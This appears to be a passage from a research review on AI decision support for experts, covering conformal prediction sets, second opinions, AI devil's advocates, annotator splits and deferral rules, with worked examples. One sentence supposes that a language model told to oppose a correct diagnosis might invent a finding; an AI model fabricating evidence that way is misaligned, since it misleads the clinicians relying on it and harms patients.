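No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each patient without further assumptions about the data. Designers can get closer by requiring 90% coverage within groups defined in advance, such as patients with previous lung disease, but they need enough past cases in every group. This helps with complex cases only if someone thought of the relevant group and the hospital's records identify its members. It wouldn't help the woman with the old radiation scar if the classifier has no label for radiation scarring, because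 changing the cut-off can't add a diagnosis to the list.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports an example of uneven coverage in a classifier that names organs on abdominal CT images. A popular version of conformal prediction met its overall coverage target but fell short where the uncertainty was highest. It produced two or more labels for only 10 of 17,778 images, so a doctor using that system would almost always see only one label.

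That version is called regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS). It ranks the labels from most to least likely, adds up their probabilities until it reaches the true label, and penalises long lists. It performed better in an image-labelling experiment described below, where its coverage stayed between about 95% and 98% for both short and long sets.

### Conformal sets against lists of three

A list of possible labels can help a person by offering alternatives, and its length can also show how unsure the classifier is. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether the second feature adds anything. They compared conformal sets, whose length varies, with lists that always contained the classifier's three most likely labels. They recruited 450 people online and randomly assigned each person to one of three tasks and to a conformal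 set, a list of three or no help. The tasks were naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to.

The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants what that coverage was. Participants could also choose a label outside the list.

| Task | Classifier's top label correct | Coverage, list of three | Coverage, conformal set | Average labels in conformal set |
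|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

Conformal sets led to higher accuracy than lists of three on every task, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. When the researchers repeated that task with less well-tuned sets, which averaged 2.77 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

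This is good evidence that a list of varying length is better than a fixed list with about the same coverage. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because conformal sets improved accuracy most when they contained a single label. A participant who sees one label is in the same position as someone using a system that shows only a label, and gains by following it. The experiment had no group that always saw only the classifier's top label, so it can't show whether sets are better than single answers. On the emotion and name tasks, the classifier's top label was right more often than the participants who had help.

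Some of the object results look like automation bias. The classifier was poor at recognising a few kinds of object, including bandages and batteries, and people shown its sets tended to do worse on these objects than people without help.

Participants chose a label from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, very close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. When given lists of three labels, they chose from the list slightly more often than its coverage justified on all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length of conformal sets may help people judge when to trust them. But the match alone doesn't show good judgement, because the percentages could also match if people had left the set when it contained the correct label.

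### Easy, hard and unfamiliar images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, using a catalogue of 1,000 labels. Each group saw either no advice, the classifier's top label, its top ten labels, or a RAPS set with a target coverage of 95%. The top label and the top ten came with the classifier's probabilities, but the RAPS set showed only labels, ordered from most to least likely. Everyone could search the catalogue and choose a label that the classifier had not suggested.

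Each person saw four ordinary photographs and twelve that were unfamiliar to the classifier because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost. The researchers also divided the images into easy and hard, according to how much probability the classifier gave the true label, and by whether the set of possible labels was shorter or longer.

Sets didn't help on easy images. On the easy unfamiliar ones, people were right 79.5% of the time with a set, 85.7% with ten labels and 89.6% with a single label, although all three displays always contained the right label. The extra labels in a set gave people more ways to go wrong, and the set included no probabilities to guide them.

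On hard ordinary images, accuracy with a set depended on how many labels it held. When the sets averaged 8 labels, people who saw a set were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% for those who saw ten labels and 55.6% for those who saw one. When the sets averaged about 51 labels, accuracy with a set was only 52.8%. The researchers suspect that people tire of working through so many labels.

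The hard, unfamiliar images show most clearly what happens when a display omits the correct label. The next table divides these images into those with shorter sets, averaging 30 labels, and those with longer sets, averaging 91.

| Advice | Truth shown, shorter sets | Accuracy | Truth shown, longer sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.6% | | 52.2% |
| One label | 0 of 10 images | 16.9% | 1 of 10 images | 40.9% |
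| Ten labels | 6 of 10 images | 36.3% | 2 of 10 images | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 9 of 10 images | 45.1% | 9 of 10 images | 51.1% |

A single label lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the first group of images, where it was always wrong. Ten labels lowered accuracy by 22 points in the second group, where they usually left out the true label. So showing a list of options doesn't in itself protect people from bad advice. The conformal sets avoided this loss by growing until they usually contained the true label, but people did no better with a set of 91 labels than with no advice.

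The overall benefit depends on the mix of easy and hard images. Hullman and colleagues put the sets' advantage over the top-ten display on unfamiliar images at only 4 percentage points, because losses on easy images offset much of the gain on hard ones. In a clinic with mostly easy cases, the same pattern could worsen results on average while improving them on borderline cases.

The good coverage on unfamiliar images was partly luck. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee coverage for images unlike those in the calibration batch, and these sets kept their coverage because blur and snow lowered the classifier's confidence. An unfamiliar image that the classifier scores with high confidence would get a short set without the right label. This could happen with the colonoscopy model that often outlined instruments as polyps.

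Each of these groups also contained only ten images. The statistical model accounted for differences between people but not between individual images, so the published intervals are too narrow. The comparisons do not isolate the effect of showing a set, because the other two displays included probabilities that were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

### Choosing only from the set

In these two experiments, the set was optional. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) also tested strict sets, from which a person has to choose. An earlier paper from the same group had proposed strict sets but tested them only with simulated experts.

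A strict set gives the designer more control over accuracy:

accuracy = coverage × share of right answers when the set contains the truth

For example, if coverage is 95% and people choose correctly 90% of the time when the set contains the true label, overall accuracy is 85.5%. Raising coverage to 99% makes the sets longer, and if that lowers the 90% to 84%, overall accuracy falls to about 83%. The best coverage is therefore a compromise that depends on how well people choose from longer lists.

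Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people online to label 1,200 distorted photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, using 16 possible labels. Participants made 194,407 choices in total. Some could choose only from the classifier's set of suggested labels, while others could also select "Other" and then pick any label. People without help were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. At every coverage level worth using, participants were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could select "Other".

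Letting people choose a label outside the set can reduce accuracy, as an invented example shows. People see 1,000 images with sets that have 95% coverage, and they choose a label outside the set for 100 of them. The correct label is outside the set for 20 of these images, and people find it for 12. It is inside the set for the other 80, and people would have chosen it for 50 of those if they had been restricted to the set. They therefore lose 50 right answers to gain 12. This freedom would improve accuracy only if people could recognise the sets that lack the correct label.

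The paper also describes a way to find the best coverage without testing every level. The method assumes that a person who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it, and that a person who misses it would also have missed it in any larger set. The designer can then learn about many levels from one answer. For a standard learning method choosing among m levels, the bound on the total accuracy lost over t answers grows with √(m × t), apart from logarithmic terms. The paper's method replaces m with its logarithm, which makes the bound about five times smaller with 120 levels. It needs the true label after each answer, which a hospital often lacks.

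Strict sets are much harder to defend for complex cases. A radiologist who knows about the woman's radiotherapy would have to report pneumonia, because it is the only label in the set. The participants in the experiment had no information beyond the photograph given to the classifier, so they had little to lose by being restricted to the set. A strict set also guarantees that the expert will be wrong whenever the system omits the correct label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare strict sets to aircraft systems that prevent a pilot from taking certain actions. But a hospital that holds a radiologist responsible for her report can hardly forbid her to write what she believes is true.

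### Whether coverage tells an expert what to do

An optional set leaves the radiologist to decide how to interpret it. Suppose she should treat for pneumonia when its probability exceeds 25%, and the hospital includes labels in the set when their probability is at least 15%.

| Film | Atelectasis | Pneumonia | Fluid | Set | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | Atelectasis or pneumonia | No |
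| Second | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 | Atelectasis or pneumonia | Yes |

If the probabilities are calibrated and she has no other evidence, she should treat only the second patient, even though the set is the same for both. Hullman and colleagues argue that coverage therefore doesn't determine what a decision-maker should do, even if she is perfectly rational. The best response depends on what else she knows and how she thinks the sets were made.

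They describe several ways a person might use a set. Suppose a doctor judges photographs of dark spots on the skin. Half of her patients have a harmless mole, a third have an age spot and a sixth have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. She refers patients to a specialist when the chance of melanoma is above 25%. For one patient, the system shows the 95% set "age spot or melanoma".

| How she uses the set | Chance of melanoma | Refers? |
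|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 17% | No |
| Gives the set 95% and divides it in proportion to her earlier estimates | 32% | Yes |
| Treats the two labels as equally likely | 50% | Yes |
| Knows that 15% of past patients with this set had melanoma | 15% | No |

A doctor who uses the second method misreads the 95% as a fact about this patient and ignores how the classifier makes its sets. For example, if the classifier adds melanoma to the set for many age spots with a slightly irregular edge, the label is weak evidence of cancer. Only the last method uses the set correctly, and it requires a record of past sets and diagnoses that doctors rarely have. A doctor who knew exactly how every feature of the photograph relates to the diagnosis would learn nothing from the set.

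Kiyani and colleagues (2025), whose result Hullman and colleagues discuss, give the best theoretical reply. They consider a cautious person who knows only the set and its coverage, and who wants to limit how bad the outcome can be at the stated rate. Her best rule is to find each action's worst outcome across the labels in the set, then take the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If a missed pneumonia counts as 3 units of harm and an unnecessary treatment as 1, she should treat whenever pneumonia is in the set. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) similarly applies conformal prediction to clinical actions under a limit on harm.

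Hullman and colleagues accept that such caution may suit some medical decisions. But for 100 patients like the first one in the film table, the cautious rule treats everyone and causes 84 units of harm, while treating nobody would cause 48. The rule answers the objection only for an expert who is willing to accept that extra harm and has no better evidence than the set.

A more practical reply is that people don't use probabilities as theory recommends either. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists got no benefit on average from probabilities that a Bayesian would have used well. Hullman and colleagues concede that people may not follow an ideal even when it is clear. They also suggest that a set might work better than a number for people who round a high probability up to certainty, because it shows them the alternative. Whether sets or probabilities work better is therefore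 an empirical question. None of the experiments described here gave people a conformal set with a probability beside each label, though those probabilities would let an expert distinguish the two films in the example.

### Effects on automation bias

An expert can't simply copy the system's answer when it offers several, which may help explain why a US rule favoured lists of options. But many sets contain only one label. Zhang and colleagues built sets for 25,000 ordinary images before selecting some for their experiment, and 13,967 of these sets had at most one label. About 4% of those (roughly 545) didn't include the correct label.

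The classifier's top label was wrong on about 4,400 of the 25,000 images, so at most one error in eight appeared as a single label. The rest came with at least one alternative, which is a useful warning. But the top label was correct in about 65% of the sets with two or more labels, so an expert who investigated all of these sets would often be checking a correct label. Designers could also use the length of the set to decide which cases to send to a human.

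A list can keep people from looking further. In the same experiment, 60% of participants with a single label reported searching the catalogue for a better match, compared with 23% and 28% in the two groups with lists. On the unfamiliar images, 48% of people with conformal sets chose every answer from the set, while only 3% of those with a single label always accepted it. Part of this difference is sensible, because the sets contained the correct answer much more often. But people with a long list may also stop considering whether the correct answer is missing from it.

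Showing the right label also didn't ensure that people picked it. On ordinary images, the right label was among those shown for 60% of the wrong answers people gave with conformal sets and 80% of those they gave with the top-ten display. Experiments that count only whether an answer matches the classifier's first choice would miss these errors.

These experiments measure automation bias less directly than the radiology experiments did, because participants didn't record their own answer before seeing the set. We can compare groups, but we can't count how many people gave up a right answer for a wrong label in the set.

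The participants in these experiments were also online workers, even where the papers call them experts. Someone searching 1,000 labels for the name of a blurred object may not have thought of the right one, and a list can supply it. A radiologist looking at a hazy patch, by contrast, already has pneumonia and atelectasis in mind. From the set, she mainly learns that the classifier couldn't separate the two, and she would learn more from a probability. A list might be more useful to her when it contains a rare disease she hadn't considered, or to a trainee who knows fewer diseases.

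There is little evidence from professionals. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews by Lu and colleagues (2022), in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Both uses fit the cautious rule well, because they depend on whether a serious condition is in the set, not on which label is most likely. But the interviews don't show whether the clinicians' decisions would improve. In an experiment by Babbar and colleagues (2022), with 15 people in each group, participants trusted sets more than single labels and thought them more useful. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the experiment was too small to detect a difference in accuracy, and greater trust without greater accuracy would be a concern.

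More recent work has mostly not tested sets on practising experts. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use sets to choose whose answers to count for each image, and report higher accuracy than with simpler selection methods. They simulated the process with labels that people had already given to everyday images, so nobody in the study saw a set. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) develops sets for a radiological task, checking the position of tubes, but leaves a trial with radiologists to future work. The proposed trial would compare the diagnostic accuracy, time and confidence of experts and novices with and without the system. To isolate the effect of the set, it would also need a group that sees only the classifier's top label.

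## Experiments that show disagreement or a second opinion

A prediction set lists the labels that one classifier could not rule out. Designers can also show an expert more than one view of the same case, and researchers have tested or proposed four ways to do this.

| Form | What the radiologist might see | How designers produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | AI: pneumonia. Colleague: atelectasis. | They ask another person or run another model |
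| Argument against the advice | AI: pneumonia. But the lung has lost volume, which suggests atelectasis. | They train a model to disagree, or instruct a language model to object |
| Split among annotators | Pneumonia 6, atelectasis 4 | They keep every annotator's label, or train a model to predict each one |
| Evidence for each diagnosis | Signs for and against pneumonia and atelectasis, with no recommendation | They measure how each feature of the input changes each label's score |

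A second opinion can agree or disagree with the advice, so a disagreement may be a sign that the advice is wrong. If the system generates an objection to every piece of advice, an objection does not indicate that the advice is wrong, although it may include a point the radiologist overlooked.

### A second adviser

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments in which online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews and saw an AI's answer for each, 15 of which were right. The first experiment had 428 participants. A control group saw only the AI's answers, and three other groups also saw another worker's answers. The researchers had chosen these other workers by how often they agreed with the AI.

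With the peers who agreed most often, participants followed the AI's wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often than the control group did, but rejected its right answers about 6 points more often. Because the AI was usually right, the smaller change affected more answers. On average, each person gained about 0.6 right answers on the five reviews the AI got wrong and lost about 0.9 on the 15 it got right. The overall change in accuracy was not statistically significant. If these effects held for other systems, such a second opinion would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about 5 points.

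The second opinions were also poor. The last two columns of this table follow from the agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report.

| Peers | Agreed with the AI | Were right | AI right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 77% | 72% | 57% |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% | 73% |
| Least agreement | 30% | 42% | 74% |

The AI was right on 75% of all reviews, so when a peer with medium or low agreement disagreed with it, participants learned almost nothing about whether the AI had made a mistake. Even when one of the best peers disagreed, the AI was more likely to be right. Participants still relied on the AI less whenever a peer disagreed. The experiment is good evidence that disagreement can make people reject correct advice, but weak evidence about the effect of a second opinion from a skilled radiologist.

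Participants probably didn't read the reviews carefully. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant spent 176 seconds on the whole task, or less than nine seconds per review. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the level of agreement as a shortcut for judging the AI, without working out who was right on each review. A radiologist who treated a disagreement as a reason to look at the film again might benefit more.

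In the second experiment, with 516 people, it made no significant difference whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. But all the opinions came from people, so the experiment tested the effect of the stated source, not the effect of the mistakes a real second model would make.

The third experiment let some participants request a second opinion, and about a third of them did so at least once. The researchers compared the 31 who asked for opinions from the most agreeable peers with similar people in the control group. Those who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% in the control group, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The matching accounted for traits such as age and education, but not for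 existing doubts about the AI, which may have led people both to request another opinion and to reject the AI's answers.

In the first experiment, people also took longer to decide when they saw opinions from peers who often disagreed with the AI. The option to request an opinion did not increase decision time, but most people never used it.

### Dissent from a second model

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. All of them saw a model's answer, and some also saw highlighted words that supported it. One group also saw a second model's opposite answer and the words that supported it. This group followed the first model's wrong answers less often than people who saw only one side, but accuracy did not change significantly.

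The dissent could have done harm even though accuracy stayed stable. The first model was right on 12 reviews and wrong on 8, and there were only two possible answers. If people rejected more of its wrong answers and their total score stayed the same, they must also have rejected more of its right ones. Reingold and colleagues correctly point out that accuracy would have fallen if dissent had only led people to reject right answers, but the gains and losses could have cancelled out.

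Another group saw words for and against the first model's answer, all from that model. This group followed the model's wrong answers more often than the group that saw a second model disagree, which suggests that counter-evidence alone does not explain the effect.

The researchers chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed. In normal use, disagreement would be less common, and experts would have to decide how much weight to give it. Reingold and colleagues also trained second models on the same data as the first and tested them on about 320 reviews. The figures in the last two columns are approximate and derived from their results.

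| Second model | Accuracy | Disagreements | Second model right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.9% | 28 | 55% |
| Training that rewards disagreement | 80.7% | 53 | 26% |

Rewarding the second model for disagreeing made it disagree more often, but most of the additional disagreements were wrong. A person would have had good reason to look again when a second model with ordinary training disagreed, but much less reason when the model had been rewarded for disagreeing.

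Agreement between the two models was also only limited evidence that they were right. The first model was wrong on about 12% of the reviews, and it was still wrong on about 8% of those where the ordinary second model agreed with it. That figure would have been below 2% if their errors had been independent, but both models had learned from the same reviews. Designers could try to reduce this overlap by training the second model at another hospital or giving it different information, such as blood tests. Experiments would have to show whether that makes agreement much more informative, because hospitals may have the same gaps in their data.

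Researchers can even produce disagreement on demand. Reingold and colleagues retrained a model on a single review until it gave the opposite answer, which worked within 20 rounds for roughly 80% of the reviews. A radiologist could get a counter-argument for almost any film this way. But the method doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the existence of a counter-argument is not evidence for or against the diagnosis.

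### An AI devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against a view to test it, whether or not they believe the argument. People are often reluctant to do this because it can make them unpopular, and their arguments may sound insincere. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo.

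The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups of two or three. They predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, using the defendants' profiles and another AI's predictions. The researchers had trained this AI on data that included no Black defendants with few previous offences. It was right on 37.5% of the test cases from that group and 62.5% of the others.

Two of the four versions of the devil's advocate made three short criticisms at the start of the discussion and then stayed silent. The other two took part throughout. After each message, the language model checked whether the message analysed the case and then whether it supported the view the model had to oppose. It wrote an objection only if both were true. In each pair, one version opposed the AI's prediction and the other opposed the group's initial majority.

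Only the interactive version that opposed the AI significantly improved accuracy over groups without a devil's advocate, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). Since Chiang and colleagues compared four designs with the same control group, a result whose interval barely excludes zero could easily be due to chance. The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of defendants the AI had seen in training, but the groups needed help most with the other kinds, on whom the AI was usually wrong. The result is therefore little evidence that a devil's advocate reduces commission errors.

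The same groups rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, although they were the most accurate. An expert team might abandon such a system even if it worked. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied a similar devil's advocate. In interviews, one junior group member said that the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another said that if the outcome was the same either way, it was better to decide without the AI and save the energy.

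The instructions given to a model also determine what kind of dissent people get. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) used a language model to challenge groups choosing between job applicants. The model's instructions were to identify the group's favourite, pick a strong rival and argue for that rival in at most 75 words, without inventing facts about the applicants. A medical version would need a similar ban on invented facts, since a model told to oppose a correct diagnosis might otherwise make up a finding to support its argument.

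### Evidence without a recommendation

Another approach is to give the evidence for every option and let the expert draw the conclusion. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared this with an AI that recommends an answer and one that plays devil's advocate. 140 online participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's help and could change their answer.

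The researchers found the evidence with LIME, a method that estimates how much each word raises or lowers the AI's score for a category. One group saw a recommended category and the words for and against it. A second group saw the words for and against each category, with no recommendation. A third group saw only the words against the category the participant had chosen. In each group, some participants had help from an AI that was 90% accurate, and others from one that was 65% accurate. Without AI help, people were right about 80% of the time.

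With the more accurate AI, the recommendation led to the highest accuracy. With the less accurate one, people were most accurate when they saw evidence for each category, but not significantly more accurate than those who saw a recommendation. They did make significantly fewer errors on the items the AI got wrong. Ma and colleagues conclude that this display may be preferable when the AI is weak. That is plausible, but the result for errors is based on seven news items. The display also marked two categories that the AI considered likely, so it still gave a strong hint.

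Hiding the recommendation, like adding dissent, therefore reduces how much people benefit when the AI is right. If the AI is much better than the expert, that loss can outweigh the protection against its errors.

In the doctoral thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (LMU Munich), Zhang (2025) examines when recommendations fail and what could replace them. In one experiment, 200 people guessed professions from short biographies with an AI's help. A decision counted as harder the more the participants disagreed about the biography, and they relied on the AI less appropriately on harder decisions. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer reduced over-reliance on easy decisions, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest decisions the highlighting tended to increase over-reliance. In another experiment, 34 people judged images while electrodes on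 their scalps measured mental workload. Their reliance was also less appropriate when the decision was harder for them.

People may therefore be most likely to accept wrong advice on borderline cases, which are the cases uncertainty displays are supposed to help with. But some of this reliance was probably reasonable, because the experiment's measure of over-reliance includes every case where someone deferred to the AI and it was wrong, even though the AI was usually right.

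The thesis also describes an experiment with 47 people in which over-reliance grew over 50 decisions, even among participants who spread them over ten short sessions. People therefore seem to check less as they get used to a system, not only because a long session tires them.

Zhang then tested an alternative with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose another airport when a simulated flight could not reach its destination. One version of the software recommended airports. Another gave hints throughout the flight about problems at nearby airports but recommended none. A third gave the same hints and added recommendations in an emergency, and a fourth showed only a table of airport data. In one scenario, the AI rated Hanover best but did not account for the heavy traffic there.

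The pilots who saw only recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than those who saw the plain table. Pilots who saw hints instead of a recommendation fell between the two groups, so leaving out the recommendation reduced the harm but did not remove it. This was a complex case, like the woman's old radiation scar, because the AI's input did not include the decisive fact. The evidence comes from a single scenario with about eight pilots per version, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

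Pilots with hints took no longer to decide than pilots with only a recommendation, because the latter had to spend time checking it. In another scenario, pilots with both decided faster, because they had already made a plan from the hints and the recommendation confirmed it. So additional information need not slow experts down if they receive it before they have to decide. A radiologist who opens a film and reports on it within minutes has less time to prepare.

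### What a six-to-four split means

In this invented example, ten dermatologists have looked at a photograph of a dark spot. Six called it a harmless mole and four called it melanoma. Another doctor now has to decide whether to refer the patient.

| Display | What the doctor learns | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | Most of the dermatologists chose "mole" | They all agreed |
| Mole, 60% | The answer is uncertain, for an unstated reason | The chance of melanoma is 40% |
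| Mole 6, melanoma 4 | Dermatologists disagreed about this photograph | The chance of melanoma is 40% |

The 60% could mean that 60 of 100 such spots are moles, or that 60% of dermatologists would say "mole". These are different quantities. Suppose that moles and melanomas are equally common among such photographs, and that every dermatologist is right equally often and makes errors independently. Each vote for "mole" then multiplies the odds of a mole by the same amount, and each vote for "melanoma" divides them by it. Four votes on each side cancel out, leaving two for "mole":

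odds of a mole = (accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))²

The chance of a mole is 69% if each dermatologist is right 60% of the time, and 94% if each is right 80% of the time. It would be 60% only if each were right about 55% of the time.

Dermatologists see the same photograph and have similar training, so their errors are not independent. They may also say "melanoma" whenever they can't rule it out, because missing one is dangerous. The hospital can find the true chance of melanoma only from past cases. If biopsies of 100 earlier spots with the same split found 85 moles and 15 melanomas, the chance is about 15%.

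Ten people are also a small sample, so the majority label can depend on who is on the panel. If 60% of all dermatologists would say "mole", about one in six ten-person panels would have a majority for melanoma, and about one in five would be tied.

The split is still useful because it shows the doctor that specialists disagreed when they had only the photograph. She could take a better picture or order a biopsy. She can't tell from the numbers whether the photograph was poor or the specialists used different criteria, so she would learn more if the display also gave their reasons.

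### Whose judgement a classifier represents

The same split means something else when the ten people are judging whether an online comment is toxic, because no test like a biopsy can settle who is right. If a website's operators want to know what share of readers would object, they can estimate it from the share of annotators who called the comment toxic. If they want to decide whether to remove the comment, they also have to choose whose objections count, since the four who objected may belong to the group the comment attacks.

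*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user choose whose views count in a classifier's decision. Classifiers usually learn from the majority label, so they reproduce the views of the largest group of annotators. Earlier systems could predict how many annotators would disagree, but not which ones. Here, a model learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The user specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict.

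When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. These results show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that moderators make better decisions when they see how the jurors split. Gordon and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which users reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves when a simulated AI gave arguments for the competing labels.

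When a model predicts how a jury of dermatologists would diagnose a skin lesion, the hospital should choose the jurors for their accuracy, because a diagnosis can be right or wrong. It should also tell doctors whether the dermatologists examined the photograph or the model predicted their opinions. A six-to-four split predicted this way comes from one model, so a single error about the lesion can make all ten predictions wrong.

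### Scoring decisions when experts disagree

In some tasks, including medical diagnosis, up to a third of expert annotators disagree with one another on an average example, according to Gordon and colleagues. This makes automation bias difficult to measure. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a dark spot as melanoma, then switches to "mole" after seeing an AI's answer. If a later biopsy finds melanoma, the switch was a mistake. But if the only check is the opinion of other doctors, and they disagree, it is unclear whether the doctor was wrong to switch.

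| Scoring rule | Score for "mole" | Score for "melanoma" | How her switch counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the ten | 1 | 0 | Helpful |
| Share of the ten who agree | 0.6 | 0.4 | Slightly helpful |
| Any label with at least three votes | 1 | 1 | Neutral |
| Biopsy | 0 | 1 | Commission error |

If a doctor's score on each case is the share of labelers who agree with her, she still gets the highest score by always choosing the majority label, though this seems fairer than marking her against the majority alone. If researchers instead ask her for the probability that a patient has a mole and compare it with the share of labelers who chose "mole", her best answer when that share is 60% is 60%, even if the patient's chance of having a mole is 85%. Counting any label with enough votes as correct avoids penalizing a reasonable diagnosis, but it cannot detect harm when the AI moves her from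 one accepted label to another.

A biopsy is the best way to tell whether this patient's spot is melanoma, but doctors mostly order biopsies for spots that worry them. A study that includes only biopsied spots leaves out most of the spots that everyone considered harmless, including any melanomas they missed. The experiments on second opinions and dissent avoided this problem by using tasks with recorded answers. Lu and colleagues also used a collection of film reviews that left out middling ratings, so their results provide little evidence about borderline cases.

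The rule for handling disagreement among labelers can greatly change a classifier's score. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.73 when the researchers counted the labels of people outside the majority.

Researchers can sometimes judge a doctor's decision without settling the diagnosis. If a missed melanoma is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, the doctor should refer the patient whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds about 9%. A doctor who sends the patient home because the AI classified the lesion as a mole has therefore made a mistake whether the chance is 15% or 40%. This method only works if all the plausible estimates of that chance lie on the same side of the threshold.

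Zhang discusses another proposal, by Fok and Weld, which judges reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person on that decision. If two loan applicants have identical profiles and only one fails to repay, a lender who followed the same advice for both used the same strategy, so it would be odd to call only one of those decisions appropriate. The proposal suits borderline cases because it does not count a sensible decision as an error when the outcome is unlucky. But researchers would have to know how accurate the AI and the expert each are on similar cases, and measuring that requires cases with trustworthy answers.

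## Withholding advice, passing on cases and asking the expert first

Designers can also change when an expert sees advice, or whether she sees it at all. Abstention and deferral both depend on how uncertain the classifier is. In a third design, the expert enters her own answer on every case before seeing any advice, so no measure of uncertainty is needed. The table applies the three designs to 1,000 films when the classifier is confident about 700 of them.

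| Design | The 700 confident films | The 300 uncertain films | Films she judges unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | She decides, with advice | She decides alone | 300 |
| Deferral | The classifier decides | She decides alone | 300 |
| Asking first | She answers, then sees advice | She answers, then sees advice | 1,000 |

### How a deferral rule assigns a case

A deferral rule uses past cases with known answers to estimate how much harm the classifier and the expert would each cause on a given kind of case, then assigns the case to whichever would cause less. In this invented example, a missed pneumonia again counts as 3 units of harm and an unnecessary treatment as 1, so the classifier recommends treatment when the probability of pneumonia is above 25%. Whatever that probability, the radiologist misses one in five pneumonias and treats one in five healthy patients.

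| Classifier's probability | Harm per 100 patients, classifier | Harm per 100 patients, radiologist | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 22 | Classifier |
| 40% | 60 | 36 | Radiologist |
| 95% | 5 | 58 | Classifier |

At 40%, the classifier treats everyone, including 60 healthy patients (60 units of harm). The radiologist misses 8 of the 40 pneumonias (24 units) and treats 12 healthy patients (12 units), for a total of 36, so the film goes to her. If her harm at 40% were 70, the classifier should keep the film even though it is uncertain. A hospital can also add the cost of her time to her column, which sends her fewer films.

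The benefit depends on the classifier and the expert having different weaknesses. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of the films where it is confident and 65% of those where it is uncertain, while the expert is right on 88% of the first group and 80% of the second.

| Who decides | Correct, 700 confident | Correct, 300 uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 665 | 195 | 860 |
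| Expert alone | 616 | 240 | 856 |
| Deferral | 665 | 240 | 905 |
| Deferral, expert now 65% right on uncertain films | 665 | 195 | 860 |

Deferring the 300 uncertain films to the expert produces 300 × (her accuracy on those films − the classifier's 65%) more correct readings than using the classifier alone, so each percentage point of her accuracy adds three correct readings. If her accuracy falls to 65%, the hospital pays for 300 expert readings and gets no more correct readings than the classifier would have given.

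The classifier also misreads 35 of the films it is confident about, and under deferral nobody checks them. They would include the film of the woman with the old radiation scar. Under abstention, the radiologist would still open that film and might notice the radiotherapy in her records. Deferral therefore suits borderline cases better than complex ones.

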